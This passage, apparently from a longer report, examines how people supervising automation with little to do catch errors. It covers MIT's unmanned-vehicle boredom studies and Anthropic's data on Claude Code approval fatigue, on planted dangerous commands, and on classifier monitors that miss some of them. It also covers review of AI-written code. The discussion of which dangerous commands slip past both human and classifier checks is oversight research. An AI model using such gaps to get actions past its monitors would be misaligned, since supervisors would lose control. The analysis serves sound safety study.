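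Results from planted events would also be too sparse to decide quickly when to return tasks. In a session with four planted events, a good controller who catches 95 percent of them would still miss at least one about 19 percent of the time, and a system that returned work after any miss would respond each time. Supervisors could learn more by combining results over weeks and looking for conditions in which many controllers do badly.

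Giving controllers secondary tasks is the cheapest remedy and probably the riskiest. The tasks may keep a controller awake, but in the NASA incident reports that Jones and Endsley studied, distraction caused far more monitoring failures than poor vigilance did. Unlike paperwork, checking each aircraft's next altitude or planning for a possible runway change would at least keep the controller thinking about the traffic.

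### Trials and acceptance in 2025

In 2025, researchers were still studying how best to hand tasks over. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), which the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory published that November, covers how handoffs and the automation's transparency affect workload, awareness and trust.

EEG triggers depend on monitoring systems that were still being tested, and Grzeszczuk and colleagues warn that staff may fear employers will use the sensors to assess them and dismiss those who do badly. They think staff may accept the systems more readily if developers refine them gradually and are open about them. The data can also benefit controllers directly, as when eye-tracking records collected to monitor fatigue help to improve the layout of a workstation. Triggers based on traffic counts or fixed schedules should cause less fear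 of being assessed, because they need no data about the controller's body. They would also be easier to test in a real facility, where managers could compare periods with and without returned tasks at the same traffic level and time of night.

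## People who supervise autonomous vehicles and AI agents with little to do

Controllers still direct most of their aircraft themselves. In some other jobs, machines already do most of the work, and a person steps in only when something goes wrong. People who operate several unmanned vehicles at once work this way, and so, increasingly, do software developers who use AI agents (AI systems that can take actions such as running commands or editing files). Do people who rarely have to act still catch the errors that matter?

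### Four hours with almost nothing to do

In the closest experiment, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 30 people each spent four hours supervising four simulated unmanned vehicles. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis on what is evidently the same experiment, gives more detail.

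The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones, while a computer planned which vehicle did what. Participants identified targets and approved missile launches. The computer also prompted them to review its plans every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

This required work took up an average of 1.87 percent of the session, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. (MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* gives 5 percent, but in the thesis that is the planned level for the 30-minute group, and the measured figure was lower.) Participants were busy 11.4 percent of the time because they also created extra searches and revised plans on their own initiative.

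The 10-minute group had about 50 percent more required work than the 30-minute group, but all three groups were busy for about the same total time. The experiment therefore can't show whether busier supervisors do better.

Video recordings showed that participants gave the screen their full attention for 34 percent of the time and divided their attention for 22 percent. They were distracted for the remaining 44 percent, mostly by phones, email, books and homework. One slept for nearly half an hour. Full attention declined over the first three hours and then levelled off. The researchers had provided internet access and magazines and had seated people three to a room, so these figures may not apply to a real control room with stricter rules.

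The best performer, a 19-year-old student, gave the screen her full attention 75 percent of the time. The runner-up was distracted for 37 percent of the session. He spent about two hours in a political argument but turned back to his vehicles roughly 42 times an hour during it. Two others in the top eight were distracted about 70 percent of the time. The top eight were distracted for an average of 41 percent of the session, only slightly less than the 44 percent average for all participants.

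Mastracchio and colleagues concluded that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They noticed the switching strategy after they knew who had scored well, and the scores depended on finding four targets and destroying two, so luck could have made a large difference. The runner-up's habit also amounts to one look every 86 seconds. This was often enough in the simulation, but the Lexington controller had only about 24 seconds to catch the wrong turn.

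Hart also compared the scores with those from an earlier experiment in which people were busy 30 to 70 percent of the time. The low-load participants had both the best and the worst scores, and Hart concluded that some people perform at their best under low workload and others at their worst.

A simpler possible explanation is that scores in the low-load session were more spread out only because it had two hostile targets, while the earlier session had five. If everyone in both experiments had a 60 percent chance of destroying each target, 36 percent of people would destroy both targets in the low-load session and 16 percent would destroy neither. In the earlier session, only 8 percent would destroy all five and 1 percent would destroy none. In the actual low-load session, more than a third of participants destroyed both targets and 17 percent destroyed neither.

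Participants who were busier found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles spent less of the time tracking known targets. According to Hart, their changes to the plan interrupted tracking that the computer would have handled better alone. Giving a supervisor more to do can therefore make an automated system worse at tasks it already does well.

The same laboratory tried periodic alerts as a remedy. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant work one four-hour session with the alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time, but may not suit people who can stay focused.

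Neither experiment was mainly a test of whether participants could catch the automation's mistakes. In the first, the computer alerted participants when a decision was needed, and they generally responded faster as the session went on, even though they were paying less attention. A supervisor may get no such alert when automation goes wrong.

### How often users of AI agents approve and interrupt

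The most detailed figures on AI agents come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and the coding agent Claude Code. In its original default mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

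Users can also let the agent run without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did it in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stepped in during about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

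Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

Part of the difference may be that people who use an agent heavily were more willing to trust it from the start. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

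The interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In 32 percent of cases, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories. The study did not count the errors that users let pass, so it doesn't establish whether experienced users catch a larger share.

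When developers built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 percent on highly complex tasks. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its requests for permission but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. However, approving 97 percent of requests would be correct if 97 percent were harmless. As with complacency about conflict alerts, showing that users check too little requires knowing how many requests they should have refused.

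### How many planted errors people catch

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only the text of the request had changed, so approving the command had no effect.

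The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier checks each action instead of the user, and the classifier blocked 89 percent. Anthropic's figures give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
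| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column is the most relevant to someone who supervises a mostly reliable system, because it covers the commands that got past the classifier. Testers refused only 6 of these 116, or 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked. People and the classifier apparently tended to miss the same commands, so a person checking what the classifier let through would have added little protection. But the testers were not working as its backup, and someone who saw only a few requests might have read each one more carefully.

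Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people. Those who clicked through requests fastest would have been more likely to reach 50 before the dangerous one appeared, and they may have been careless from the beginning. Some of the decline could therefore reflect differences between the testers.

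Anthropic's testers had a much lower detection rate than the students in Oklahoma, who found about nine in ten same-altitude pairs even among 16 aircraft. The low-prevalence effect may have contributed, because the testers had a coding job to do and no particular reason to expect a dangerous command, whereas the students knew what to look for. The testers did have enough to do, since the agent kept sending them requests.

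Developers might do better on their own projects, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, since it was deciding whether to make auto mode the default in a product it sells. Even so, a modest improvement in human performance would not close the gap between 14 and 89 percent.

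Anthropic's evidence from real work is weaker. The company looked at sessions that its safety system had flagged for review and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These percentages don't give the rate of harm across all sessions, just as the share of controllers' errors that occur in light traffic doesn't give the error rate in light traffic. They also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each mode.

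### Whether these supervisors have too little to do

Most people using Claude Code had only short quiet periods, at least in the months before February 2026. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, after which the user had a result to read or a question to answer. By early January, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, lasted more than 45 minutes.

Automatic checking should make quiet periods more common. Cursor, which makes another AI coding tool, has a similar mode in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Cursor reports that only about 7 percent of chats in this mode interrupt the user at all.

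Unlike the participants at MIT, a developer who leaves an agent running does not have to watch it, and can write other code, attend a meeting or start a second agent. Supervising the first agent may then take almost no effort while the developer's total workload is high. If the developer misses an error, the cause could be competition from other work, as it was at Überlingen, in which case giving them more to do would make the problem worse.

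Evidence from code review suggests that reviewers have too much work. Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of pull requests.

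| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total tripled, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

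Reviewers may have spent less time on each change because they were busy, as busy controllers do with each aircraft. They may also have trusted the automated review to find mistakes, or seen no need to comment on simple changes. He and colleagues did not test which explanation was correct.

They found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But someone has to notice a fault before reversing or fixing it, and He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss some defects. The study does not show what proportion of errors the reviewers caught.

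AI-written changes also get less human review in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations and found that another person had reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

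The same paper found the least review among contributors it calls "fleet operators", a name that suggests they run many agents at once. Other people reviewed fewer than 30 percent of these contributors' pull requests. But the rate for this group was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference between this group and other contributors.

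None of these studies varied the load on people supervising AI agents while keeping the agents' errors the same. Anthropic's testers all did the same kind of work. The load on He's reviewers doubled, but the AI models, the size of the changes and the review tools changed too. Researchers could run an equivalent of the Oklahoma experiments by planting the same errors for people supervising one, four or sixteen agents.

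### When a better agent leaves as many missed errors

An agent that makes fewer errors doesn't necessarily leave fewer for the user to suffer from, because its supervisor may catch a smaller share. Suppose that an agent does $N$ tasks, makes an error in a fraction $e$ of them, and has a supervisor who misses a fraction $m$ of its errors. The numbers of missed and caught errors are

$$\text{missed} = N e m, \qquad \text{caught} = N e (1-m).$$

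If $e$ halves and $m$ doubles, the number of missed errors stays the same. In an invented example:

| | Tasks | Agent's error rate | Errors | Share missed | Errors missed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Better agent | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| Better agent, twice the output | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 40% | 40 | 60 |

In the last row, the agent is twice as reliable as the original, but twice as many errors get through. This case matters because higher output is one of the main reasons companies adopt agents.

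The supervisor's miss rate could rise because they expect fewer errors, pay less attention, or have more work to check. It could also rise without any change in the supervisor, if a better agent stops making obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to see. The commands that got past Anthropic's classifier fit this explanation, since people were also worse at spotting them.

A rise in the miss rate can cancel only so much of the improvement, because the rate can't exceed 100 percent. It can double only if the supervisor was catching at least half of the errors to begin with. Anthropic's testers already missed 86 percent. If an agent with supervisors like these made half as many errors, the number missed would still fall by 42 percent even if the supervisors caught none. The testers' detection rate fell by about 70 percent between the early and late requests, but their miss rate rose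 only from 83 to 95 percent.

Expecting fewer errors also doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit of having fewer, if the supervisor starts out good at catching them. In the earlier signal-detection example, the observer missed a larger share of conflicts when they were rarer, but cutting conflicts from 10 percent of aircraft pairs to 1 percent still reduced the number missed from 220 to 51 in every 10,000 pairs.

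Counting how often a supervisor steps in can hide all of this. With the better agent in the example, the supervisor catches 30 errors instead of 80, which by that count looks like a large improvement. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so it probably did make fewer errors. But interventions would also have fallen if staff had simply noticed fewer of the errors. The company can separate these explanations by planting errors, because it then knows how many there were to find.
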